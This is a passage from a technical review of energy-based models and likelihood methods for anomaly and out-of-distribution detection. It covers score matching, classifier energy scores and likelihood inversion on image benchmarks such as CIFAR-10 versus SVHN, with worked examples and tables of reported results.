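Score matching avoids Z by comparing slopes instead of heights. If the log-density of the model has the same gradient as that of the data everywhere, the two densities are equal, because each must integrate to one. The gradient of the data's log-density is unknown, but Aapo Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that integration by parts removes it. What remains is a loss that needs only the energy function and the training inputs:

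loss = average over the data of Σᵢ [½ (∂E/∂xᵢ)² − ∂²E/∂xᵢ²]

The squared slope is small where the energy surface is flat, and the curvature lowers the loss where the surface bends upwards, so minimizing the loss shapes the surface to have valleys with training inputs at the bottom. Suppose the energy is ax²/2 and the data have mean 0 and variance 4. The loss is then 2a² − a, which is smallest at a = ¼. This gives an energy of x²/8, the correct energy for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4.

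Computing the second derivatives is too slow for large inputs, because the work generally grows with the square of the dimension. Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent proposed in 2011, avoids them by adding noise to the data. It corrupts a training input x into x̃ = x + σz and trains the energy so that its gradient at x̃ matches (x̃ − x)/σ². Moving a noisy input in the direction that lowers its energy then brings it, on average, closer to clean data. The same objective trains the diffusion models of the previous section, but their networks usually output only the gradient, whereas an energy-based model also outputs the energy.

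The model learns the density of the noisy data. For standard normal data and noise with σ = 0.5, the learned variance is 1.25 instead of 1. Less noise reduces this error, but Song and Kingma show that the variance of the loss grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which makes training harder.

Noise-contrastive estimation turns the problem into classification. The researcher chooses a noise distribution with a known density p_n and trains a network to tell data from noise. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has log-odds of

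log p(x) − log p_n(x)

so adding log p_n(x) back gives the log-density. An input with log-odds of 2 and a noise log-density of −5 has a log-density of −3. Grathwohl and colleagues consider the method hard to extend to high-dimensional data. Random pixels look nothing like a photograph, so the classifier can separate them using crude cues and learn little about which photographs are likely.

Score matching, denoising score matching and noise-contrastive estimation all leave regions where training does not directly constrain the energy. Score matching averages its loss over the data, so it influences the energy in empty regions only through the smoothness of the network. Denoising score matching also covers the area around the data that the noise reaches, but no further. Because of this limit, Yoon and colleagues cite earlier findings of false high-density regions in denoising autoencoders.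 Noise-contrastive estimation raises the energy only where the chosen noise falls.

### Deep structured energy-based models

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, built one of the early deep detectors of this kind. The energy is half the squared distance from a learned centre minus the summed outputs of a neural network. They used a fully connected network for tables, a recurrent one for sequences and a convolutional one for images. To avoid sampling, they trained all three by denoising score matching, which they implemented as a denoising autoencoder whose reconstruction of x is

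f(x) = x − ∇ₓE(x)

The model provides two abnormality scores, the energy E(x) and the reconstruction error ‖x − f(x)‖², which equals the squared slope of the energy. They usually agree, because normal inputs lie near minima of the energy, where both the energy and its slope are small. But the slope is also zero at a local maximum. For example, if normal inputs form two equal bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, the density at 0 is 45 times lower than at 3, so the energy at 0 is high even though the reconstruction error there is zero.

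Zhai, Cheng and colleagues argue that anomalies in high dimensions are very unlikely to fall near local maxima of the energy, so reconstruction error remains a reasonable score. Flat regions and saddle points also have small slopes, but the argument doesn't cover them. In their experiments, the energy score had a higher F1 than reconstruction error on eight of nine datasets.

The energy score's advantage over older methods depended on the data. On tabular data, it did slightly better than the best alternative for network intrusions (0.740 compared with 0.735) and newsgroup posts (0.748 compared with 0.740). It did worse on thyroid records, which have only ten dimensions, scoring 0.838 compared with 0.848 for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. The gap was larger on sequences of daily fitness records, where the energy score reached 0.823 and the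 best alternative 0.750. In the image test, one CIFAR-10 category counted as normal and the other nine as anomalous, and the energy score reached 0.878 compared with 0.852 for the best alternative.

Later detectors still use this approach. *STEP* (2026) uses body poses to detect anomalies in videos of human movement. It learns an energy by denoising score matching at several noise levels, then combines the energy estimates from those levels into one abnormality score.

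### Image models trained with sampling

Du and Mordatch's model, which later papers call IGEBM, computes energy with a deep convolutional network and uses the sample buffer described above. Du and Mordatch limited how sharply each layer's output could change with its input, because steep slopes made the Langevin steps unstable. They also lightly penalized large energies. Without this penalty, the difference in energy between data and samples stayed stable, but the energies themselves drifted to values that caused numerical errors.

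The energy of IGEBM, trained on CIFAR-10, detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.63. The likelihoods of Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, scored 0.24 and 0.32. Averaged over five kinds of unfamiliar image, the AUROC was 0.62 for IGEBM, 0.42 for Glow and 0.47 for PixelCNN++. One of the five was uniform noise, which all three models detected perfectly. Without it, IGEBM's average falls to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

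Du and Mordatch suggest that negative sampling helps remove false low-energy regions. They also think it helps that the energy function evaluates the whole image at once, whereas PixelCNN++ works pixel by pixel and a flow must stretch one connected distribution over separate groups of images.

Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy model, JEM, adds class labels. They compute an image's energy from a classifier's logits, using the same formula as the classifier score in the first section. What makes JEM different is its training objective:

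log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Standard classifier training increases the first part, and Langevin samples provide the gradient for the second. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.67 against SVHN and the same AUROC against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from other categories.

These scores beat IGEBM's, but the same JEM network did better with the probability of the most likely class as its score, reaching 0.89 against SVHN and 0.87 against CIFAR-100. A standard classifier, with no energy training, reached 0.93 and 0.85. On these tests, the labels seem to have contributed more to detection than the learned density did.

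### Reconstruction error as an energy

Yoon and colleagues designed the normalized autoencoder to stop autoencoders from reconstructing anomalies well. It defines the energy as the reconstruction error itself:

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Z

Here T is a temperature that sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows. The gradient derived above now lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on negative samples. If the network reconstructs an anomaly accurately, the anomaly has a high density under the model, so a good sampler should find it, and training will then raise its reconstruction error. Ranking inputs by error is also equivalent to ranking them by likelihood in this model, unlike in a VAE.

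The method depends on the sampler finding those inputs, so Yoon and colleagues designed one around the autoencoder. Inputs that the network reconstructs well tend to lie close to the set of images its decoder can produce. The sampler therefore starts from a random latent vector and runs a Langevin chain in the latent space to find vectors whose decoded images have low reconstruction error. It then decodes the result and runs a second chain from there on the pixels. For images, Yoon and colleagues first trained the network as an ordinary autoencoder, which was essential for good results.

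A test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, separates the effect of the sampler from that of the model. Each model trained on nine digits, with the tenth treated as anomalous, and the test was repeated for every digit. The task is difficult because the other digits can contain the parts of the missing one; a 4 on top of a 7 looks much like a 9. An ordinary autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.677. A normalized autoencoder had 0.679 with contrastive divergence and 0.682 with persistent chains, so normalization with these samplers barely improved the result. With the new sampler, the average rose to 0.955. When the digit 1 was the anomaly, the AUROC was 0.131 for the ordinary autoencoder, 0.098 with contrastive divergence and 0.919 with the new sampler.

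The improvement was as large on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.175 to 0.920. Yoon and colleagues used known anomalies to choose the settings, with plain grey images for the digit experiments and MNIST digits for the photographs. The final tests used different anomalies. A user without example anomalies would have to choose the settings some other way.

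A successor, *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Noh and colleagues, 2023), makes the sampling easier by keeping the chains near the data, but not too near. It builds on an existing method that adds noise to a training input and trains the energy to recover the original. Each chain in that method has to explore only the neighbourhood of one input, which is much more stable. However, the method produces models that detect anomalies poorly, because the negative samples cover too little of the input space.

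Manifold projection-diffusion recovery adds the noise inside an autoencoder. It encodes the input, perturbs the latent vector and decodes it, which changes features such as colour and shape rather than adding noise to individual pixels. The sampling chain starts from this altered input and produces negative samples, which train the energy function to assign high energy to inputs that partly resemble normal data. Using several autoencoders makes the negative samples more varied. The autoencoders can be small, with 1.5 to 3 million parameters for CIFAR-10, compared with about 44 million for Glow. The method performed strongly on images, feature vectors and sound recordings.

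### Energies that rank anomalies as normal

A model that learns an energy can still score anomalies as more normal than the normal data, a failure called likelihood inversion. The table lists AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, and values below 0.5 indicate an inversion. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces.

| Score | Tested by | SVHN | Single-colour images | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM energy | Grathwohl and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
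| IGEBM energy | Yoon and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| JEM energy | Grathwohl and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder error | Yoon and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Normalized autoencoder | Yoon and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

IGEBM inverts on single-colour images in both comparisons, and Du and Mordatch's own figure is also 0.30. The comparisons give conflicting results on SVHN, so it is unclear whether the model inverts there.

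*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* lists a lower figure for IGEBM on SVHN, 0.43, in a table that also gives 0.67 for JEM's likelihood. But the table's three IGEBM values match those Grathwohl and colleagues obtained from the highest class probability of a version trained with class labels. They are not energy scores, so the 0.43 is not evidence that the energy ranks SVHN images as more normal than in-distribution ones.

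JEM's likelihoods seem to depend partly on an image's composition and class. When Grathwohl and colleagues ranked generated images by likelihood within each class, the highest-ranked all showed a centred object on a white background, while the lowest-ranked had colourful, forest-like backgrounds. Across all classes, the 100 generated images with the highest likelihood were all cars.

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) compared plain energy-based models with other density estimators on tabular and image data. It found that on most datasets the energy-based models were not inherently better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

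## What does the energy score of an ordinary classifier measure?

The models in the previous section acquire their energy through sampling or a substitute for it. A network that engineers have trained only to sort inputs into classes needs neither, because its logits already supply an energy. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Weitang Liu and three colleagues proposed using it as an abnormality score for any trained classifier:

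E(x) = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i and T is a temperature. Liu and colleagues set T to 1 because larger values made detection worse.

The energy depends mostly on the largest logit. For example, logits of 5, 0 and 0 give an energy of −5.01. With ten classes, the energy is always between minus the largest logit and 2.3 below that. An input therefore passes as normal if at least one class has a large logit.

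### Energy and softmax confidence

The usual score before this one was softmax confidence, the probability of the most likely class. The softmax formula divides exp(f_max), where f_max is the largest logit, by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms, with T = 1, gives

log(softmax confidence) = f_max(x) + E(x)

Normal inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, so the two parts offset each other and softmax confidence does not reflect the overall size of the logits. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with an SVHN house number. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave them softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. By the formula above, their top logits were about 11.2 and 7.1.

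*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) shows algebraically that the two scores also respond in opposite ways to the other logits. If the second logit in the small example rises from 0 to 5, the energy falls from −5.01 to −5.70, which makes the input look more normal, but the softmax confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.50, which makes it look less normal. Neither response is always better. In the paper's comparison of image classifiers, softmax confidence did best with a ResNet-50d, energy with a MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone with a Swin Transformer.

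### Results on the original benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested a WideResNet, a convolutional network, on six datasets of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, switching from softmax confidence to energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

On some datasets, one metric improved while the other got worse. On images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The same happened on SVHN, with smaller changes. Energy did better at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, but worse at enough other thresholds to lower the AUROC.

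With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, so the detector still accepted nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar images. About three quarters of the improvement came from one dataset, cropped scenes from LSUN. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the nearest class, did better, at 54.04%.

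### Fine-tuning with auxiliary outliers

Liu and colleagues also trained the energy directly, using a pool of auxiliary outliers. These are images that carry no class labels but that the researchers know, or assume, to be outside the training classes. The pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, from which they had removed all CIFAR images. They added two squared hinge terms to the cross-entropy loss, each averaged over its own images and multiplied by 0.1:

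max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² and max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first term penalizes training images whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalizes outliers whose energy is below the margin m_out. m_in must be well below m_out to open a gap between the two groups.

The main text of the paper swaps the candidate values for m_in and m_out, listing −3 to −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. The appendix gives the best values for CIFAR-10 as −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out, which fit the loss. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses −25 and −7 in a loss of the same form.

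The photograph and the house number from the earlier example show why the order of the margins matters. If the photograph is a training image and the house number an outlier, the appendix's margins give the photograph a penalty of 11.81², or about 139, and the house number a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5. Training therefore lowers the photograph's energy and raises the house number's. If the margins are instead −5 for the training image and −23 for the outlier, both penalties are zero and the hinge terms have no effect.

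Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU and reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%, with almost no change in classification accuracy. Outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the class probabilities to be uniform on the same outliers, reached 8.53%. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning reached 47.55% and outlier exposure 58.10%.

These detectors had already trained on a wide range of unfamiliar images, an advantage the plain score lacks. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of outlier exposure depends on the choice of outliers. The method improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most other datasets, but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes, such as noisy or blurred ones. They tested the softmax version, so the size of this drop may be different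 with energy fine-tuning.

### Does this energy track density?

Liu and colleagues say their score is aligned with the density of the inputs. Wu, Ye and colleagues start from a joint model of inputs and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z. Summing over the classes gives p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, the same relation as in an energy-based model. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of training inputs because it raises the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum over classes.

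The trouble is that ordinary training never fits p(x, y). Cross-entropy depends only on p(y|x), the class probabilities, and these don't change if every logit goes up or down by the same amount. For example, logits of (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) both give the first class a probability of 0.9999 and split the rest equally between the other two. The loss is identical whichever class is correct, yet the energies are about −10 and −5. Nothing in the loss favours the lower energy for common inputs or the higher one for rare inputs. (JEM, described in the previous section, adds a separate training term for p(x).)

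Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, state this as a theorem. Yixuan Li was also an author of the 2020 paper. Take any positive function φ(x) and multiply p(x, y) by it for every class. The class probabilities stay the same, because φ(x) cancels:

p(x, y)φ(x) / [p(x)φ(x)] = p(y|x)

But the energy, which was −log p(x), becomes −log[p(x)φ(x)]. Since φ can be any positive function, the energy need not reflect the density. For example, if φ(x) = 1/p(x)², the classifier's predictions and loss are unchanged, but its energy is log p(x), which is lowest for the rarest inputs.

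Real networks don't choose φ arbitrarily, and the way they train suggests what the score does measure. For any training example, the gradient raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers all the others combined. In the final layer, these changes cancel when added up over the classes, so they never alter the sum of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, gradually shrinks that sum to zero. The logits of every input then add up to the same constant. If that constant is zero, a little algebra gives

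E(x) = average of log p(y|x) over all the classes

For the probabilities in the example, the logits would be 6.67, −3.33 and −3.33, and the energy −6.67. In such a network, the energy is low when the rejected classes have extremely small probabilities. Softmax confidence is nearly 1 whether those probabilities are one in a thousand or one in a million, but their logarithms differ, so energy can separate inputs with almost the same confidence. On this account, the energy score uses more of the information in the class probabilities than softmax confidence does, but it contains no separate estimate of density.

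Fine-tuning does fix the level of the logits, since the hinge terms depend on absolute energies. Liu and colleagues had also tried a loss based only on the difference in energy between training images and outliers, but the energies did not settle. However, the two margins train the network to separate its training images from one particular pool of outliers, which is a different task from estimating density. Wu, Ye and colleagues point out that the partition function Z can be left out when ranking inputs with a fixed network, but that it changes during fine-tuning, so lowering an input's energy doesn't necessarily raise its likelihood. Their estimates of Z from benchmark images fluctuated considerably during tuning.

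Their alternative loss needs no outside images. It compares the energies of training images with those of rotated, blurred or otherwise altered copies, so Z cancels. Training with it on CIFAR-10 gave an average FPR95 of 15.33% across six unfamiliar datasets.

### Making the energy a density of features

Burapacheep and Li's remedy, INK (short for "intrinsic likelihood"), restricts the form of the logits. The network scales its feature vector z, the internal representation just before the logits, to length 1. Each class c has a direction μ_c, also of length 1, and the logit is μ_c·z/τ, where τ is a temperature. They then model each class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a cluster on the surface of a sphere whose density is proportional to exp(μ_c·z/τ). If the classes are equally common, adding up their densities gives

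τ log Σ exp(μ_c·z/τ) = τ log p(z) + constant

The left side is the negative of an energy score. The constant is the same for every input because all the clusters are equally concentrated. For example, suppose two classes point along the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, with τ = 0.1. A feature vector pointing along either axis scores 1.00, one halfway between the axes scores 0.78, and one pointing directly away from that midpoint scores −0.64.

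The theorem is about the density of features, and very different images can have the same features. It also assumes that the features form these clusters, but the training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so a low loss doesn't show that the clusters exist.

INK works well on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, here in 1,000 classes. With a ResNet-50, its average FPR95 on three clearly different datasets was 15.27%, compared with 38.39% for the energy of a standard network. On NINCO, whose images are more like the known classes, the figures were 48.15% and 60.58%. But INK changes the training as well as the score. KNN+, which also uses features on a sphere but scores inputs by their distance to training examples, reached 21.87% on the first three datasets, so much of the gain may come from the features. When trained on CIFAR-100, INK did worse than standard energy on images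 similar to the known classes (FPR95 of 61.83% against 59.31%).

### Directions the last layer ignores

An input can also have unusual features and still get an ordinary energy. Most classifiers compute their logits from the features h with a linear layer, f = Wᵀh. If there are more features than classes, some changes to the features have no effect on any logit. These changes make up the null space of Wᵀ. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that two inputs whose features differ only by such a change have exactly the same energy.

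Suppose a network has three features and two classes, and the logits are the first two features. Inputs with features (4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 50) then have the same energy, even if the third feature never exceeds 1 in the training data. One of the networks in the study has 128 features, so with ten classes there are at least 118 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting the score. These changes don't affect softmax confidence either, since it also depends only on the logits.

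Some other directions affect the logits only slightly. Moving the features a distance d perpendicular to the null space changes the logits by at least d times the smallest nonzero singular value of W. If that value is close to zero, an input can be far from the training data and still have nearly the same energy as a training input.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose a penalty that raises the smallest singular value, and an extra linear layer that compresses the features before the last layer. The extra layer shrinks the last layer's null space, but some changes to the original features still don't affect the logits. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, and any linear map from 128 features to ten logits has a null space of at least 118 dimensions. If compression helps, it must do so by changing which features the network learns.

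Their results fit that reading. They started from VOS, a detector that trains its energy on synthetic outliers. On CIFAR-10, compressing 128 features to 96 and adding the penalty reduced the average FPR95 from 33.30% to 25.48%. Compressing to ten features without the penalty, which eliminates the last layer's null space, raised it to 37.18%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compression and the penalty together reduced another detector's FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.93%, but the penalty alone raised it to 65.90%. All the experiments used one fixed random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

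### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even to a network without these technical weaknesses. They argue that scores based on logits use uncertainty about the label as a stand-in for unfamiliarity, although the two are different, and they show errors in both directions.

Some normal inputs are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and these images had much higher label uncertainty than the rest. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Energy may not avoid this problem. A second large logit lowers the energy if the top logit stays fixed, but ambiguous images can also have a smaller top logit, which raises it.

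Other inputs are unfamiliar but easy for the classifier to label. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same high confidence it had for real trucks. With ImageNet classifiers, all the logit scores did about as well as guessing at detecting images of striped textures as abnormal.

Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three unfamiliar datasets to measure how common such errors are. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for each of the other logit scores, including energy. Larger models and broader training lowered the error rate. On ImageNet-OOD, energy had an FPR95 of 78% with a ResNet-50. With the largest model, which had been pre-trained on images from across the internet, the figure was 47%, so nearly half of the unfamiliar images still passed as normal.

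Results on text vary just as much. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, used energy to detect requests to a virtual assistant that fell outside its 150 known purposes. Energy achieved an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.45 for softmax confidence. But when Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies how two sentences relate, energy accepted as normal 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. Those pairs involve the same relations as the training data and differ mainly in their source, so there was little to make the classifier's outputs differ.

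### How the score compares today

A detector can be useful if its score ranks enough unfamiliar inputs above normal ones, even if that score isn't a density. *TriScore* (2026) still treats energy as a standard baseline and describes it as stronger than softmax confidence in many large-scale settings because it preserves the scale of the logits. Published comparisons only partly support this. The table shows averages over several unfamiliar datasets, except in the last row, which covers only NINCO.

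| Training data and network | Tested by | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Liu and colleagues | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Wu, Ye and colleagues | 37.2% | 48.2% | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Liu and colleagues | 80.4% | 73.6% | 0.755 | 0.796 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Wu, Ye and colleagues | 57.4% | 56.3% | 0.786 | 0.802 |
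| ImageNet, ResNet-50, clearly different images | Burapacheep and Li | 51.5% | 38.4% | 0.853 | 0.899 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, similar images | Burapacheep and Li | 56.9% | 60.6% | 0.800 | 0.797 |

The large improvement in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 reverses in the later comparison, partly because the two comparisons use different test datasets. But the results also differ on datasets they share. Against SVHN, the energy score's FPR95 barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.1%, while softmax confidence's FPR95 fell from 48.5% to 25.8%. The original advantage therefore depended partly on how badly softmax confidence did with one network.

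Stronger detectors often keep the energy formula and change what goes into it. ReAct caps unusually large activations before the network computes its logits. In Burapacheep and Li's comparison, this reduced the FPR95 on clearly different images from 38.4% to 26.3%. *TriScore* corrects for classes whose logits are high for almost every input. It subtracts each class's average logit on normal data, computes the energy, and combines the result with two other signals.

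*Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses energy as one part of a larger score for detecting anomalous pixels. Energy supplements a measure of the direction of each pixel's features, because an anomalous pixel's features can point in a normal direction even when its logits are unusual. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses energy thresholds to sort a mixed unlabelled pool during training.

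All these methods need a classifier, and therefore class labels. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) compared energy with a density score computed from the features of a network trained without labels. On the dataset that differed most from the training data, energy reached an AUROC of about 0.90 and the density score 0.85. The two scores used different networks, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gap.

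## Which unfamiliar inputs receive high likelihood?

Under Bishop's proposal, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles should give house numbers a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this and found the opposite. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, then computed the average bits per dimension (lower means more likely) for several kinds of input.

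| Input | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from an unfamiliar dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| One constant image | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

House numbers received 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image over 3,072 values. The density of an average house number was therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. The gap between clothing and digits was about 880 bits per image. Histograms showed that the likelihoods of the unfamiliar images were generally higher, so a few extreme images did not cause these gaps.

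Training had the expected effect on each dataset taken alone. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave held-out SVHN images 2.057 bits per dimension, about 1,000 fewer bits per image than the CIFAR-10 model gave them. The failure appears only when one model's scores for different kinds of image are compared, as a detector must do.

### Changing the model and the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs of datasets. They also found it when they trained Glow on other data. Glow trained on CelebA faces assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. Glow trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

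They then looked for a cause in the flow's latent and volume terms. SVHN's latent term was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, as one would hope, but its volume term was much higher, which at first suggested that the volume term was the cause. To test this, they trained a constant-volume version of Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, so that the volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still received higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

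Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting parameters barely changed the gap. Stopping early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

Swapping the two datasets changed the result. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and Glow trained on MNIST gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits. Kamkari and colleagues measured this asymmetry with a normalizing flow, which had an AUROC of 0.063 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, and 0.987 with the roles reversed. A good result in one direction is therefore weak evidence of a good result in the other.

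Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported the CIFAR-10 result, with an AUROC of 0.075 for Glow against SVHN. Their VAE trained on FashionMNIST showed a milder inversion, with an AUROC of 0.423 against MNIST. The CIFAR-10 model did better on other inputs, reaching 0.756 against CelebA, 0.938 against small ImageNet pictures and 1.000 against random noise. But its AUROC was only 0.506 against CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, so likelihood barely separated them from upright ones.

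### The variance analysis

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a mathematical account of which datasets a model will favour. They approximated the log-likelihood by a second-order expansion around a point x₀, which keeps the slope and curvature at that point and ignores everything else. If the training data and the unfamiliar data both have mean x₀, the slope cancels when one subtracts the two average log-likelihoods:

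average for unfamiliar data − average for training data ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at x₀, Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the unfamiliar and training data, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The formula is easy to check in one dimension. A model that fits N(0,1) has a log-likelihood of −x²/2 plus a constant, so H is −1. If the unfamiliar data have mean 0 and variance 0.25, their average log-likelihood is higher than that of the training data by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375, because they cluster more closely around the peak of the density.

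For constant-volume Glow, inserting the measured variances of CIFAR-10 and SVHN gives

difference ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the latent distribution and the α's depend on the model's weights. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, summed over all pixel positions. Since squares can't be negative, the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are. This fits the results with ensembles and over the course of training. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

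The account also fits the ImageNet results. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets and SVHN the smallest, and SVHN received the highest likelihood from the ImageNet model. The account also predicts that lowering an image's contrast raises its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by graying images, moving every pixel value towards 128, the middle of the scale. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose, so a washed-out photograph can receive a more normal score than the original.

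The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The expansion is accurate only close to x₀, while real images lie far from the average image. Nalisnick and colleagues call it a crude approximation.
- The two datasets must have equal means. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN the means differ by less than 38 pixel levels in every dimension, which they consider close enough.
- The covariance matrices must be diagonal, so the formula ignores how pixels vary together.
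- The flow must have constant volume and a latent density whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, as a Gaussian's does. The derivation also leaves out the nonlinear networks that compute the shifts, and it does not cover ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or VAEs.

Ignoring correlations is a serious limitation for images, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Just and Ghosal (2019) object in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* that the account examines each dimension separately. They point out that a ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance in every dimension, yet the two shapes never touch.

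Modelling the correlation between two pixels can reverse which data receive the higher average likelihood. Suppose both pixels have mean 0 and variance 1 in the normal data, with a correlation of 0.9, while in the unfamiliar data they have mean 0, variance 0.8 and no correlation. Apart from a constant, a Gaussian model that ignores the correlation gives the normal data an average log-likelihood of −1 and the unfamiliar data −0.8, so the unfamiliar data score higher. A Gaussian that includes the correlation gives the normal data −1 and the unfamiliar data −4.2, again apart from a constant. This model assigns low likelihood to pairs of very different pixel values, which are rare in the normal data but more common in the unfamiliar data.

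Just and Ghosal fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10, and its likelihood separated SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0. Two masked autoregressive flows, which use fully connected networks instead of convolutions, did equally well. The inversion on this pair therefore depends on the model. With FashionMNIST as the training data and MNIST as the unfamiliar data, the Gaussian reached 0.865 and a small flow 0.918, but a larger version of that flow fell to 0.735, and the largest model in the comparison, a different type of flow, scored 0.5. The more flexible flows detected digits worse even though they fitted the clothing images better.

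### Simple images

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) looked for a pattern in which unfamiliar images receive high likelihood. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored eleven other datasets, all resized to 32 × 32 pixels. They also scored each image without a trained model, using its file size after lossless PNG compression and counting larger files as more abnormal. The table gives AUROC for most of these datasets.

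| Unfamiliar images | Glow | PixelCNN++ | PNG size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single random colours | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.356 |
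| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The datasets on which likelihood inverted consist of plain images, many with large empty backgrounds. Likelihood did not invert on the more detailed photographs, but it detected them poorly. Glow scored 0.582 on CIFAR-100, barely above its 0.564 on held-out CIFAR-10 images, which are normal.

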